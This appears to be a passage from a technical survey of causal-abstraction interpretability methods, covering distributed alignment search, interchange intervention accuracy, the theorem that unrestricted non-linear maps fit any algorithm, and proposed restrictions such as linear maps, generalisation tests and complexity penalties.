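### When the whole state is the wrong reference

All this assumes that the swap should produce the source's own answer, but in many tests it should produce a different one. In the first hierarchical equality example, copying left equality alone should turn the output True, but copying the whole state leaves it False. The correct swap therefore has a larger effect than copying the whole state, which also copies right equality, a real variable that returns the output to False.

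The same applies to the position variable in *MIB* and to the facts in RAVEL. For RAVEL's variables, half the questions in *MIB* are about a fact that should stay the same, and copying the full vector changes it along with everything else. So we'd expect the full vector to score low there, and DAS's lead over it isn't evidence of an inflated effect.

A planted network allows tests on two kinds of input pairs. When the source and base inputs differ in left equality but agree on right equality, the predicted answer is the source's own, so the search can be compared fairly with replacing the whole state. When the inputs differ in both, the test shows whether the search has separated the two variables.

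Even in a fair comparison, the reference measures only the size of an effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz note that the illusory direction in the copy network has exactly the whole-state effect, so it passes the comparison. The direction for name order that Makelov and colleagues accepted in GPT-2's residual stream had a larger effect than the whole stream. Such an excess can't count as further evidence that a direction is right, but it doesn't prove that the direction is wrong.

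The check takes little compute because it needs no gradients and at most five altered runs per test pair at each site. But Tanyel and Ayvaz copied only the last token of each part of the sentence and combined at most two parts, so their check would miss an effect that requires copying three parts or an earlier token.

### Inputs on which an abstraction holds

A single IIA also hides where the failures are. An IIA of 0.78 could mean that a swap fails now and then on all kinds of inputs, or that it always works on some and often fails on others. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, developed a way to tell these apart:

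1. Keep only inputs that the network answers correctly.
2. Find a candidate site and subspace, for example with DAS.
3. Swap between every two inputs in both directions. Connect the two if the output matches the algorithm both times, for every variable in the algorithm.
4. Look for large groups in which at least 98% of the pairs are connected. Each such group is a bucket.
5. Train a classifier to predict the bucket of a new input.

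The first test used a GPT-2-sized network trained to compute "(A and B) or C", where A, B and C are comparisons between tokens and each is true half the time. DAS searched for the final answer and found an early site with an IIA of about 0.78. The inputs fell into two buckets, depending on whether "A and B" was true. Swaps within a bucket nearly always worked, but swaps between buckets often failed.

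This is what one would expect if the site held only C. Copying C would then produce the following scores:

| Value of "A and B" | Share of pairs | IIA |
|---|---|---|
| False in both inputs | 56.25% | 100% |
| True in both inputs | 6.25% | 100% |
| Different in the two inputs | 37.5% | 50% |

The average is 81%, close to the observed score. The site carries a different variable from the one the search was meant to find.

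Li and colleagues also used the buckets to propose a better algorithm. They added "A and B" as a variable, and DAS found a site where it aligned almost perfectly. An earlier site aligned only partly, and sorting the inputs there revealed A as a separate variable. They conclude that the network computes "(A and B) or C" rather than the equivalent "(A or C) and (B or C)". However, the network learned only from inputs and outputs, so there is no planted algorithm to check this conclusion against.

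The second test used Gemma-2-2B-Instruct. A prompt lists ten events, such as "John fills a cup with beer", and then asks about one of them. The proposed variable is the position of that event in the list. Copying the whole state in layer 15 worked in both directions for only 24% of pairs. The good bucket consisted mainly of questions about the first three events and the last one, and questions about the other six usually fell outside it. IIA was 98% on new inputs selected by a classifier using sparse autoencoder features. Because copying the whole state involves no learning, a poor search can't explain the failures in the middle of the list.

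The third test applied multi-task DAS to the language spoken in cities in *RAVEL*, using Llama-3.1-8B. IIA was 14.3% on new pairs, but about 98% within a bucket of mostly English-speaking cities and within another of mostly Spanish-speaking ones. Li and colleagues conclude that the subspace separates a few large language groups but doesn't represent language in general.

Even that may be too generous. Swapping the language between two English-speaking cities shouldn't change the answer, so a swap that did nothing would also score well in that bucket. The same is true in the logic task when "A and B" is true, because the answer is then always True. The bucket where "A and B" is false is more informative, because the answer still depends on C. A paper should therefore report each bucket's size and IIA along with the share of its pairs for which the predicted answer changes.

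In a planted network, one could sort the inputs by whether a swap works, first swapping the planted subspace and then the one DAS found. Inputs that fail only with the DAS subspace would point to an error in the search. For inputs that fail with both, training probably never planted the variable properly.

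## The proof that unrestricted non-linear maps fit any algorithm

All the searches so far used linear maps, and rotations did poorly on variables that a network may hold in a non-linear form, such as the carry in two-digit addition. A more flexible map might find these variables. But Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the map can be any invertible function, then under five assumptions every network that solves a task matches every algorithm that solves it with an IIA of 100%, so a perfect score would not show which algorithm the network uses.

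### Swaps through any invertible map

An alignment map φ turns the activations of a layer into an equally long list of new coordinates. The theorem allows any φ that has an inverse, which means that no two activations share the same coordinates and every list of coordinates belongs to some activation. For a base activation u and a source activation v, the swap is

h′ = φ⁻¹ [ (I − M) φ(u) + M φ(v) ]

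where M again selects the coordinates to copy. With φ(h) = Rh, this is the swap in standard DAS. But φ may also bend the space of activations, or tear it apart and rearrange the pieces, because the theorem doesn't require it to be continuous. In a transformer, φ acts on a whole layer, including all token positions.

According to the theorem, the algorithm is an "input-restricted distributed abstraction" of the network, which is the kind of match DAS tests for. "Distributed" means that a variable may occupy coordinates of φ(h) instead of individual neurons. "Input-restricted" means that a swap may copy only values that the network produces on some input, possibly after earlier swaps of the same kind. "Abstraction" means that the network gives the algorithm's output after every such swap, whether it changes one variable or several.

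### The five assumptions

The theorem assumes the following:

1. There are countably many inputs, so one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on.
2. In every layer, different inputs produce different activations.
3. Every output is reachable from every layer. For each output, some activation in that layer makes the rest of the network prefer it, without a tie.
4. The network has room for the algorithm. Each variable can have a neuron of its own, the neurons follow the order in which the algorithm computes the variables, and every layer has at least one neuron to spare.
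5. The network gives the right answer on every input.

Text and digital images are countable, because the infinitely many strings of text can be listed by length and there are only finitely many digital images of a given size. The equality task has uncountably many inputs in theory, because its objects are vectors of arbitrary real numbers. On a computer, every number has finite precision, so the inputs are countable. But the proof also treats activations as real numbers with unlimited precision, which no computer stores.

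For transformers with random weights, Sutter and colleagues prove that different inputs almost surely have different activations in every layer. If an MLP or attention block computes the same result for two different activations, the residual connection keeps them different by adding the original activations back in. If the results differ, the two sums can be equal only if a certain weight has exactly the value that cancels the difference. A weight drawn from a continuous distribution has zero probability of taking that value. Since there are countably many pairs of inputs, the probability that this happens for at least one pair is also zero.

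Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, extend the result to trained models. They prove that different prompts almost surely have different final states at the last token, even after training for any finite number of gradient descent steps. They also found no collisions in billions of comparisons on six language models. Their proof requires smooth activation functions, and rounding the weights or giving two tokens the same embedding could still cause collisions.

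Collisions are much easier to find in small networks. In the hand-set equality network from the first section, all eight neurons are zero whenever both pairs match. One candidate algorithm carries the first object forward and does all the comparing at the end. If A, B, C and D are different objects and we swap in the first object from the source ABCD, this algorithm predicts True for the base AABB and False for the base CCBB. But the two bases have identical activations, so the altered runs are identical too, whatever map we use, and one of them must give the wrong answer.

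In ten repetitions, Sutter and colleagues found no collisions among 1,280,000 random inputs to the equality networks they had trained themselves. But some activations were very close. When they compared all the inputs with a random subset of 10,000, the smallest distance averaged 0.085 for the inputs and 0.0003 for the activations in the third layer. A map that has to tell such inputs apart must be sensitive to tiny differences in their activations.

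Reachability can fail if a model has many possible outputs and a small final state. Suppose the final state is a single number h, and the scores of three tokens are −h, 0 and h. The second token never has the highest score alone, since all three tie at h = 0 and one of the others scores higher at every other value of h. Language models have far more tokens than dimensions, so some tokens could be unreachable in the same way, but Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that this is rare in practice.

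*On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (Jiang and Haghtalab, 2025) supports the assumption for earlier layers. Many transformer blocks normalise their input x, apply a continuous function f, and add x to the result. Normalisation keeps the input to f within a bounded region, so f can add only a bounded amount, while x can take any value. The paper proves that such a block can produce every output vector. If the final state can produce some token, a suitable state in an earlier layer can therefore produce it too. The paper also shows that plain two-layer MLPs often lack this property, but the theorem on non-linear maps only needs every answer to be reachable, not every vector.

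The room assumption rules out algorithms that are too long for the network. For example, an algorithm that computes five variables one after another can't fit into a network with three hidden layers. Sutter and colleagues expect most reasonable algorithms to fit into modern networks. They defend the assumption of perfect accuracy by arguing that nobody would look for the algorithm in a network that can't do the task. But few networks are right on every input, so this assumption is usually only approximately true.

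### Building the map layer by layer

Before constructing φ, Sutter and colleagues decide which coordinate will represent which variable, with one coordinate for each. They then work through the network from input to output and choose φ in each layer so that three statements hold:

- The coordinate for a variable determines the variable's value.
- If the rest of the network runs from this layer, it gives the algorithm's output, even after swaps in this layer or earlier ones.
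- The spare coordinates determine the values of all variables in earlier layers.

The construction has six steps:

1. At the input, there is nothing to build. The network and the algorithm receive the same input, and they give the same output because the network solves the task.
2. In a layer without variables, φ leaves the activations alone. Since different inputs still have different activations, the layer loses no information about earlier variables.
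3. In a layer with variables, list all the activations that can occur before a swap in that layer. The list is countable because the inputs are. Give each activation new coordinates, so that no two activations have the same number in any position. There are always enough numbers, because the real numbers are uncountable.
4. List the combinations of coordinates that only a swap in this layer can create. This list is countable too. Each combination determines the variables' values and the base input, so it also determines the output that the algorithm demands.
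5. Give each of these combinations an activation of its own that makes the network produce the demanded output. Reachability guarantees one such activation. Because the network is continuous and the output wins without a tie, all activations close enough to it also produce that output. This leaves uncountably many to choose from, even after excluding those already in use.
6. Match the remaining activations with the remaining coordinates in any one-to-one way, so that φ has an inverse everywhere.

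In step 3, the coordinate that supposedly represents left equality has a different value for every input, so it identifies the entire input. One can compute left equality from that value, but also right equality, the first object and any other property of the input. Step 5 then builds the algorithm's answers into φ⁻¹, so the network only has to turn the chosen activation into an output.

The proof needs slightly more than the second assumption when the algorithm has variables in several layers. An early swap can create an activation that no input produces, and the network must also preserve the information in that activation until the next variable's layer. Distinct activations for ordinary inputs don't guarantee this. Researchers usually run DAS in a single layer, where this gap doesn't matter.

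### A network with four inputs

The earlier network for "p and q" is small enough that we can construct such a map by hand. Its hidden layer holds p in one neuron and q in the other, and the network outputs True if they add up to more than 1.5. A different algorithm first checks whether p equals q, then outputs True if they are equal and p is 1. This algorithm gives the right answer on all four inputs, but the network never checks whether p and q are equal.

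To make the algorithm fit, we give each activation a label with two parts. One part is the value of the variable, equal or unequal. The other is a remainder, a number from 1 to 4 that identifies the input. Writing 1 for equal and 0 for unequal turns each label into a pair of coordinates. The four inputs use four of the eight possible labels. A swap can create the other four, so we assign each of them an unused activation that gives the output the algorithm demands:

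| Label | How it arises | Output demanded | Activation | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal, 1 | Input (0, 0) | False | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Unequal, 2 | Input (0, 1) | False | (0, 1) | 1 |
| Unequal, 3 | Input (1, 0) | False | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Equal, 4 | Input (1, 1) | True | (1, 1) | 2 |
| Unequal, 1 | Swap into (0, 0) | False | (−1, 0) | −1 |
| Equal, 2 | Swap into (0, 1) | False | (−1, 1) | 0 |
| Equal, 3 | Swap into (1, 0) | True | (2, 0) | 2 |
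| Unequal, 4 | Swap into (1, 1) | False | (0, −1) | −1 |

Take (1, 0) as the base and (0, 0) as the source. The algorithm copies "equal" from the source and keeps p = 1 from the base, so it predicts True. In the network, the swap works as follows:

1. The map turns the base activation (1, 0) into the label "unequal, 3" and the source activation (0, 0) into "equal, 1".
2. Copying the variable from the source gives "equal, 3".
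3. The inverse map turns this label into the activation (2, 0).
4. The sum is 2, so the network outputs True.

All 16 ordered pairs of inputs give the right output, so the algorithm has an IIA of 100%. The five assumptions enter at different points:

- Countable inputs allow us to list the labels. Here there are only eight.
- Distinct activations allow each input to have its own label. If both neurons held p + q instead, (0, 1) and (1, 0) would have the same activation. Swapping in "equal" should give False for one and True for the other, and no map could do both.
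- Reachability provides the activations in the last four rows. If no activation other than (1, 1) gave True, there would be nothing left for "equal, 3".
- The room assumption provides a second coordinate for the remainder. With only one neuron, the swap would replace everything the network knows about the base.
- Perfect accuracy makes the first four rows correct. Their activations come from the network, so we can't choose them.

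### How few swaps depend on the network's own answers

In this example, half of the 16 swaps end at an activation that one of the four inputs produces. In the published construction, each coordinate identifies the input, so the variable's coordinate and the remainder each have four possible values, giving 16 combinations. Only the four in which base and source are the same input correspond to ordinary activations, and the construction can map the other 12 to any output.

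With n inputs, there are n² ordered pairs, and the network's own answers matter for only n of them. If we drop the assumption of perfect accuracy but keep the others, even a network that gets every input wrong can reach an IIA of

1 − 1/n

This is 75% for four inputs and 99.9% for 1,000. It helps explain why Sutter and colleagues could also train non-linear maps to fit algorithms to models that can't do the task.

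### Why the theorem doesn't cover rotations

The same network shows that the theorem fails for linear maps. Compare two swaps:

| Base | Source | Source minus base | Sum before the swap | Output demanded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0, 0) | (−1, 0) | 1 | True |
| (1, 1) | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | 2 | False |

A linear map computes the change in the activation only from the difference between source and base. That difference is the same in both rows, so the sum must change by the same amount in both. But the sum has to rise by more than 0.5 in the top row and fall by at least 0.5 in the bottom row. No invertible linear map, including a rotation, can do this, however many coordinates it copies. The best rotation gets 13 of the 16 swaps right.

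Restricting DAS to linear maps therefore lets it reject some wrong algorithms, although the controls with ordinary maps showed that others can still pass. The dilemma in the paper's title is that linear maps may miss real variables, while unrestricted maps fit any algorithm.

### What the proof leaves open

The theorem shows that a suitable map exists, but not that gradient descent would find it. Building the map requires knowing every input, the algorithm's output for every swap and the network's output for the chosen activations. Sutter and colleagues describe this as an extreme form of overfitting. With 1,000 inputs, the published construction has to place 999,000 new combinations for a single variable, and one placement need not help predict another.

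The theorem also doesn't guarantee that a map built for some inputs works on others. Suppose we add a fifth input to the example, p = 2 and q = 0. Its activation is (2, 0), which already has the label "equal, 3", so the map would classify 2 and 0 as equal. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* similarly argues that, in general, if an algorithm matches a network on n inputs, another network can behave identically on those inputs but no longer match the algorithm once input n + 1 is included. The commenter finds this unsurprising, but thinks researchers should say more about which assumptions would rule out such cases.

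The map need not be continuous, but requiring it to be smooth, as in the original DAS paper, wouldn't solve the problem when the number of inputs is finite. In two or more dimensions, a smooth map with a smooth inverse can move any finite set of points to any other positions, as long as no two points end up in the same place. Such a map can therefore reproduce all eight rows of the table, though it may have to stretch some regions enormously, especially when activations lie as close together as in the third layer of the equality network.

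### Planted and unplanted variables both pass

Suppose someone planted p in the first neuron of the "p and q" network. An unrestricted search can recover it perfectly, because one of the maps it allows leaves the activations unchanged. But the equality variable, which nobody planted and the network doesn't compute, gets the same score with the map in the table.

A test that every network passes provides no evidence that a particular network contains the variable. If a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that it does, and an unrestricted map would reach 100% accuracy either way, the chance is still 50% after the test. Planting the variable more carefully doesn't help, because the theorem applies however well the planting succeeds.

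Location and subspace recovery also become uninformative. The proof works for any layer that is large enough, so a search could find the variable in every such layer. The proof also fixes the variable's coordinate before constructing the map, so its position tells us nothing about the network.

Planted networks that discard information are a partial exception. In the hand-set equality network, no map can recover the first object from the hidden layer, because inputs with different first objects share the same activations. A failure to recover it would be informative even with an unrestricted map. But the two equality variables are still available in that layer, so a pass on them wouldn't show how the network uses them.

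The activations after a swap can also differ even when the scores are the same. Swapping p in the "p and q" network always produces an activation that one of the four inputs produces. With the equality map, eight of the 16 swaps produce activations that no input does, such as (2, 0). This alone doesn't prove that the algorithm is wrong, because swapping a real variable can also create unusual activations.

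## Trained non-linear maps, and the restrictions proposed in reply

The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists for every algorithm, but not that anyone could find it. In the same paper, Sutter and colleagues trained non-linear maps by gradient descent and tested them on new pairs of inputs. Many scored close to 100%, including some for networks with random weights.

### A map with an exact inverse

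An alignment map needs an inverse, because the coordinates have to become activations again after the swap. Most neural networks have no inverse. Sutter and colleagues used a reversible residual network (RevNet), a design from 2017 that has one by construction. Each layer splits its input into two halves, x₁ and x₂, and computes

y₁ = x₁ + F(x₂)

y₂ = x₂ + G(y₁)

where F and G are small neural networks. Subtracting in the opposite order recovers the input:

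x₂ = y₂ − G(y₁)

x₁ = y₁ − F(x₂)

F and G don't need to be invertible themselves, so they can be as complicated as we like. Adding layers or enlarging F and G makes the map more flexible.

A single layer can align an algorithm that no linear map can. For example, the network for "p and q" holds p and q in two neurons and outputs True if they add up to more than 1.5. The best rotation got 13 of 16 swaps right for the wrong algorithm, which first checks whether p equals q. Let x₁ be q and x₂ be p. Let F(x) be 2|x|, capped at 2, and let G be −3 at 0, −1 at 1, and 0 from 2 upwards, and linear in between.

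| Input (p, q) | y₁ | y₂ |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | −3 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | −1 |
| (1, 0) | 2 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 3 | 1 |

We use y₁ as the coordinate for "p equals q". With (1, 0) as the base and (0, 0) as the source, the algorithm predicts True. The swap takes y₁ = 0 from the source and keeps y₂ = 1 from the base. Inverting the map gives p = 1 + 3 = 4 and q = 0 − 2 = −2. They add up to 2, so the output is True. The other 15 swaps also give the predicted output.

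As in the proof, y₁ encodes the whole input, not just whether p equals q. We chose F and G by hand, whereas Sutter and colleagues had to learn them from examples.

### The third layer of the equality network

Sutter and colleagues compared three kinds of map on hierarchical equality, using networks with three layers of 16 neurons. The identity map left the neurons unchanged, and a search assigned neurons to each variable one at a time. The linear map was the orthogonal matrix used in standard DAS, and the non-linear map was a ten-layer RevNet. They trained each map on 1,280,000 interventions and tested it on 10,000 others.

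The identity map generally scored lowest. With linear maps, IIA for the two equality variables fell sharply in the third layer, as in the original DAS experiments. With the RevNet, IIA was close to its maximum in every layer. The non-linear results therefore didn't support any particular location for the variables in the network, whereas the linear results had suggested one.

A simple case shows how this can happen. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe a model that stores left equality and the final answer instead of left and right equality. No information is missing, because right equality is True exactly when the other two values agree. Suppose a layer stores these two values as 1 for True and −1 for False, and compare two swaps of left equality:

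| Base | Source | Source minus base | Answer before the swap | Answer the algorithm predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (−1, 1) | (−2, 0) | True | False |
| (1, −1) | (−1, −1) | (−2, 0) | False | True |

A linear map must make the same change in both rows, but the answer has to change in opposite directions. A non-linear map can compute right equality, hold it fixed and change the answer accordingly. It would score 100% in this layer, even though the rest of the network only needs to read the answer and may ignore left equality. The real third layer may store something different, but a layer like this would produce the same pattern of scores.

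The most flexible map also achieved an IIA above 80% in the first layer of an untrained network, for the algorithm with both equality variables. Later layers of untrained networks were easier to align than earlier ones. As the network learned the task, simpler maps gradually reached an IIA similar to that of the most flexible map.

The algorithm that carries the first object forward was an exception. Its IIA stayed around 50% with all three kinds of map, although the theorem seems to imply a perfect match. Sutter and colleagues checked whether the RevNet had failed to generalise or had failed to fit the training data. IIA on the training pairs didn't exceed 0.55 with the full training set, but it exceeded 0.99 with only 1,000 pairs. They conclude that the RevNet was too small to fit the very complicated map that the full set requires.

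Distances between activations suggest why this map is hard to learn. In the third layer, the smallest distance between activations was about 0.0003 for inputs with the same two equality values and about 0.015, or 45 times as large, for inputs that differed in at least one. The corresponding ratio for the inputs was about two. Inputs with different objects but the same equality values therefore end up relatively close together in the third layer, and a map for the first object would have to separate them again.

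The researchers found similar results on a second task with six objects, where the correct output is

(a==b and c==d) or (c==d and e==f)

The first algorithm computes the two bracketed parts. The second computes c==d and, separately, whether a==b or e==f. With linear maps, the second algorithm scored higher, and the first approached 50% in later layers. With the ten-layer RevNet, both scored almost perfectly everywhere.

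### Names in untrained language models

The language-model experiments used the indirect object task and four Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person named. The algorithm then outputs the other person's name. Only the first tokens of the two names count as possible outputs, so guessing would be right about half the time.

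Sutter and colleagues swapped half the dimensions of a middle layer in models of four sizes, of which only the two larger learned the task. With a RevNet as the map, the algorithm aligned perfectly with randomly initialised models of all four sizes. After full training, the two models that never learned the task aligned less well than their untrained versions, though still to a considerable degree. Sutter and colleagues suggest that small models' activations become concentrated in a few directions late in training, which makes the information harder for the map to extract.

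They also followed the largest model through training:

| Map | IIA during training |
|---|---|
| RevNet, 8 layers | Nearly perfect at every step, including before training |
| RevNet, 4 layers | Mostly similar, with a dip at step 1,000 |
| RevNet, 1 or 2 layers | Perfect only later in training |
| Linear | Rises with the model's own accuracy and nears 100% only at the end |

The model began to learn the task around step 3,000. At step 1,000 it may have been predicting common words mostly without using context, which would explain the dip. Of the maps here, only the linear one has a score that would show roughly when the model learned the task. Even so, its IIA sometimes exceeded the model's accuracy, so Sutter and colleagues suspect that linear maps may partly learn the task too.

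These maps were hard to train. For the untrained 31-million-parameter model, the loss stayed flat between steps 4,000 and 6,000 and then dropped suddenly. Two passes over a million interventions in batches of 256 take about 7,800 steps, so a researcher who stopped after 6,000 would have reported a failure. The two smaller models also needed 64-bit numbers to converge. When the experiment was repeated with five differently initialised versions of the largest model, one that had learned the task couldn't be aligned, probably because the map had trained badly. A low score from a flexible map is therefore weak evidence that a variable is absent.

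In the main experiment, no sentence appeared in both the training and test sets, but the same names could. The most important check was one in which Sutter and colleagues repeated the experiment on the largest model with entirely different names in the two sets. The RevNet no longer found an alignment in the random network, so its earlier perfect score there had apparently depended on the particular names used in training. In the trained network, the RevNet still aligned perfectly, and the linear map did reasonably well.

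### Keeping the search linear

The most direct response is to allow only linear maps. Muratore and Mathis (2026) do this in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, explicitly because a successful non-linear alignment shows less. They add the practical reason that a swap along fixed directions is a projection, so its size can be compared with the changes that swaps between real inputs normally produce.

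Their method doesn't require the researcher to write an algorithm, only to list the possible answers and state which one a swap should produce. On the *MIB* benchmark, it performs on par with ordinary supervised alignment given the same data and training budget. Muratore and Mathis point out that IIA uses only the algorithm's output, never its variables or steps. Even under the restriction, therefore, a linear subspace with a high score can steer the answers as intended without showing which algorithm produced them.

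The restriction excludes the match with the equality check in the "p and q" network and the swap of left equality in the layer that stores the answer, but it doesn't exclude every false match, as the parasite features showed. It also excludes some real variables. In work from 2024 that Sutter and colleagues cite, Csordás and colleagues trained small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one token at a time, to repeat a sequence. The networks used a different order of magnitude, rather than a different direction, to store the token at each position.

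Decimal numbers give a simple picture of such a code. Suppose one neuron stores two digits, so that 3.7 means 3 followed by 7. The rest of the network reads both digits and outputs them. Swapping the first digit should work like this:

| Base | Source | Source minus base | Correct result | Change needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.7 | 8.2 | 4.5 | 8.7 | 5 |
| 3.2 | 8.7 | 5.5 | 8.2 | 5 |

A linear map multiplies the difference between source and base by a fixed factor. The two rows need factors of 1.11 and 0.91, so no linear map gets both right.

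A one-layer RevNet can separate two digits stored in one number, such as 3 and 7 stored as 3.7, if the site has a spare neuron that is always 0. Let x₁ be the spare neuron and x₂ the number, let F round down to a whole number, and let G(y) = −y. For 3.7, the layer outputs y₁ = 3 and y₂ = 0.7. Copying y₁ = 8 from the source and inverting the map gives x₂ = 0.7 + 8 = 8.7 and returns the spare neuron to 0. The network produces this same activation naturally when it stores 8 and 7.

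Some curved arrangements don't cause this problem. Sutter and colleagues also mention that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. A circle lies in a plane, so a rotation can capture it with two dimensions. Linear maps fail when two variables share the same directions, as the digits do.

We could therefore use a planted digit code to measure how much DAS misses because it is restricted to linear maps. Since we would know the variable was there, a low score would mean that the search had missed it.

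### Requiring success on new inputs

Philosophers faced a version of this problem long before neural network researchers did. On an early view, a physical system implements a computation if some mapping between their states makes their transitions match. Critics replied that, with enough freedom in choosing the mapping, almost any system would implement almost any computation. Geiger and colleagues connect these "triviality arguments" to the present debate, arguing that mappings must preserve the effects of interventions and that studying generalisation and prediction is the best way to decide which mappings to allow.

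A researcher can put an implementation claim to a test it could fail by fitting the map on some inputs and then checking, without changing the map, whether it gives the right answers on others. If the researcher instead fits the map after seeing the right answer to every swap, a perfect score does not predict how the map will do on new inputs.

Such a test can work, since the one with disjoint names separated the random Pythia model from the trained one. But new inputs alone aren't enough. The objects in the equality task are random vectors, so practically all the test objects were new to the map, and the random network still exceeded 80%. A random layer preserves most of the information in its input, so a flexible map can learn to compare the objects itself. It will then also work on new objects, even though the network never compares them.

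We have to judge how different the new inputs should be. In the digit code, suppose we train the map on first digits from 0 to 7 and test it on 8 and 9. The learned version of F has to form a staircase with one step for each digit, and the training data don't determine where the last two steps are. The map would probably fail, and we would wrongly reject a real variable. If we instead hold back combinations of digits that appeared separately in training, such as 3 with 7, the staircase still works, but we would have no reason to expect the same of a map that has memorised a separate result for each pair of inputs.

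With a planted variable, we can run both kinds of test and see which the correct map passes. We can also see whether the network itself works on the new inputs, because even the correct map will fail if it doesn't.

### Weighing accuracy against complexity

Another proposal is to accept some non-linearity but count it against the result. Researchers had the same argument about probes, because a sufficiently powerful probe may learn to compute a variable instead of finding it in the activations. Sutter and colleagues list several responses from that debate:

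- Compare the probe's accuracy with its accuracy on arbitrary labels, as CausalGym later did for DAS.
- Measure accuracy at many levels of complexity and report the whole trade-off.
- Count how many bits it takes to describe the labels with the probe's help, so that a probe that is hard to learn scores worse.
- Find the variable without using labels at all.

Sutter and colleagues say that none of these proposals settled the question for probes, and they find no principled way to weigh an alignment map's accuracy against its complexity.

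The Pythia results still suggest that the complexity of the map is informative. Before training, the algorithm matched the largest model only with a deep RevNet, but later in training one or two layers were enough. Reporting the smallest successful map at each stage would show this change, which is completely invisible in the eight-layer score. Limiting the map to one layer would exclude the random network.

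But a fixed limit can also exclude the correct map. If F and G are built from units that output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged, the false match in the "p and q" network needs only four units for F and two for G. The correct map for the digit code needs a staircase with nine steps, at two units per step, plus one unit for G. A limit of ten units would allow the false map and reject the correct one.

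The two networks have different numbers of inputs, so the counts aren't directly comparable. How the required size grows is more informative. If we add a third digit, so that the neuron holds numbers such as 3.72, the map still needs nine steps to recover the first digit, although they have to be steeper. A memorised map has to fit new combinations whenever we add inputs. But a map that computes the variable itself, as one may in the random equality network, doesn't have to grow either.

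The limit also depends on how we measure size. A rotation of 4,096 dimensions has millions of parameters, while the false map for "p and q" has only a few, so counting parameters would make the rotation look far more complicated.

We could use planted variables to calibrate how heavily to penalize a map's complexity for one type of network. We could plant codes that need maps of known size, then record the smallest map that finds each code and the smallest that fits a rival algorithm we did not plant. A complexity penalty is useful only if these two sizes differ.

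### Which changes of coordinates keep a variable's meaning

The restrictions so far limit the search. Another approach is to ask which answers we can tell apart using the evidence. Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) study this for blocks in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* A block is a group of coordinates that together represent one high-level variable. They assume a correct match between blocks and variables, and ask which changes of coordinates are guaranteed to preserve it.

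Their theorem allows any invertible change within a block, however non-linear, followed by a reordering of coordinates, as long as we keep track of where each block went. These are the only changes that preserve every match built on those blocks.

They illustrate the failure with two variables that are each 0 or 1. The new coordinates are

y₁ = x₁ XOR x₂, and y₂ = x₂

where XOR is 1 if exactly one of its inputs is 1. In the old coordinates, an intervention can simply set x₁ to 0. In the new ones, the same intervention has to copy the current value of y₂ into y₁. It no longer sets one coordinate to a fixed value, and recovering x₁ now requires both coordinates.

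The layer that stores left equality and the answer has the same structure. Turning it into left and right equality mixes the two blocks, so the theorem does not guarantee that the variables keep their meaning. A particular match may still hold after a change that mixes blocks. In another of Zaghw and colleagues' examples, the change adds one block's value to both coordinates of another block. The high-level variable depends only on whether those two coordinates differ, so the addition does not affect it.

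Adding an invertible non-linear map within each block after the rotation makes DAS no more flexible, because copying a transformed block from the source and then undoing the transformation gives exactly the source's original block. A RevNet is more flexible than a rotation only because it mixes blocks non-linearly, and this mixing also makes false matches possible. Forbidding non-linear mixing between blocks would reduce the method to standard DAS, which misses the digit code.

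Zaghw and colleagues also tested their idea on artificial data. They trained eleven autoencoders, which compress an input and reconstruct it, and kept the five that reconstructed it accurately. They changed a variable by editing one block in a reference model, then translated the edit into the other four. The outputs matched data in which only that variable had changed, with a normalised squared error of at most 0.012. The models' structure matched the process that generated the data, and the researchers used the variables' true values to match them with blocks. The result shows that variables can keep their meaning across separately trained models under these favourable conditions, but it does not show that a search like DAS can discover the blocks.

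The same procedure could check a search on a planted network. If several searches found the planted variable, a map fitted within blocks should translate one search's result into another's. The results should be harder to translate if the searches succeeded by mixing blocks in different ways.

### Saying what the evidence identifies

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make the broader demand that researchers name the exact quantity they are trying to learn, the interventions they use, and the set of explanations that fit the evidence equally well. A quantity is identifiable if it has the same value under every explanation in that set.

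Their example is a language model that refuses harmful requests. If changing its activations changes how often it refuses, researchers may say that the intervention has this effect under the conditions they tested. They may not say that they have found the model's refusal mechanism, or that the effect will hold for new attempts to get around its refusals.

For DAS, the set consists of all algorithms and maps that score equally well. In the "p and q" network, the algorithm that keeps p and q separate and the one that has already combined them both score perfectly with rotations, but the equality check does not. With unrestricted maps, all three score perfectly. Restricting the maps to rotations makes the set smaller, but the algorithm still isn't identifiable. We can instead report an effect, such as the accuracy of a specified kind of swap on a specified set of inputs.

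This demand excludes claims that go beyond the evidence, whichever map produced them, but it can also exclude true claims. If someone planted the algorithm that keeps p and q separate, it would be true that the network uses it, but IIA couldn't justify choosing it over the rival. For a non-linear variable, the set is larger still unless we can defend a limit on the map. Joshi and colleagues accept that identifying a variable requires assumptions, and ask researchers to state them and check whether they hold in practice.

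### Planting a non-linear variable

For a related comparison, Sutter and colleagues used IIT to train a network on the six-object task so that its second layer stores the two bracketed parts, in 12 neurons each. They then searched for this algorithm and for the rival that computes c==d separately, using identity, linear and non-linear maps. This comparison is an exception to the lack of published DAS runs on IIT-trained networks, and the rival algorithm serves as a control. But the variables lie along neurons, so the comparison doesn't test whether a non-linear map can recover a variable that linear maps miss.

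A small addition would make that test possible. Rotating the activations hides a planted variable from a search over neurons, and a fixed non-linear map can hide it from a search over rotations:

1. Plant the variable with IIT and check it on new pairs of inputs.
2. Pass the activations at the site through a known RevNet, and apply its inverse before the next layer. The network's output stays the same for every input.
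3. Search between the RevNet and its inverse, using rotations and then larger and larger non-linear maps.
4. Do the same for a plausible algorithm that nobody planted, and in a network with random weights.

The inverse of the RevNet recovers the planted variable exactly, and we can make the RevNet as simple or as complicated as we want. If a search with a map of the same size fails, the failure is due to the search, because a map that works exists. The score can't be used to choose between the planted algorithm and the one nobody planted if both score equally high with the same map.

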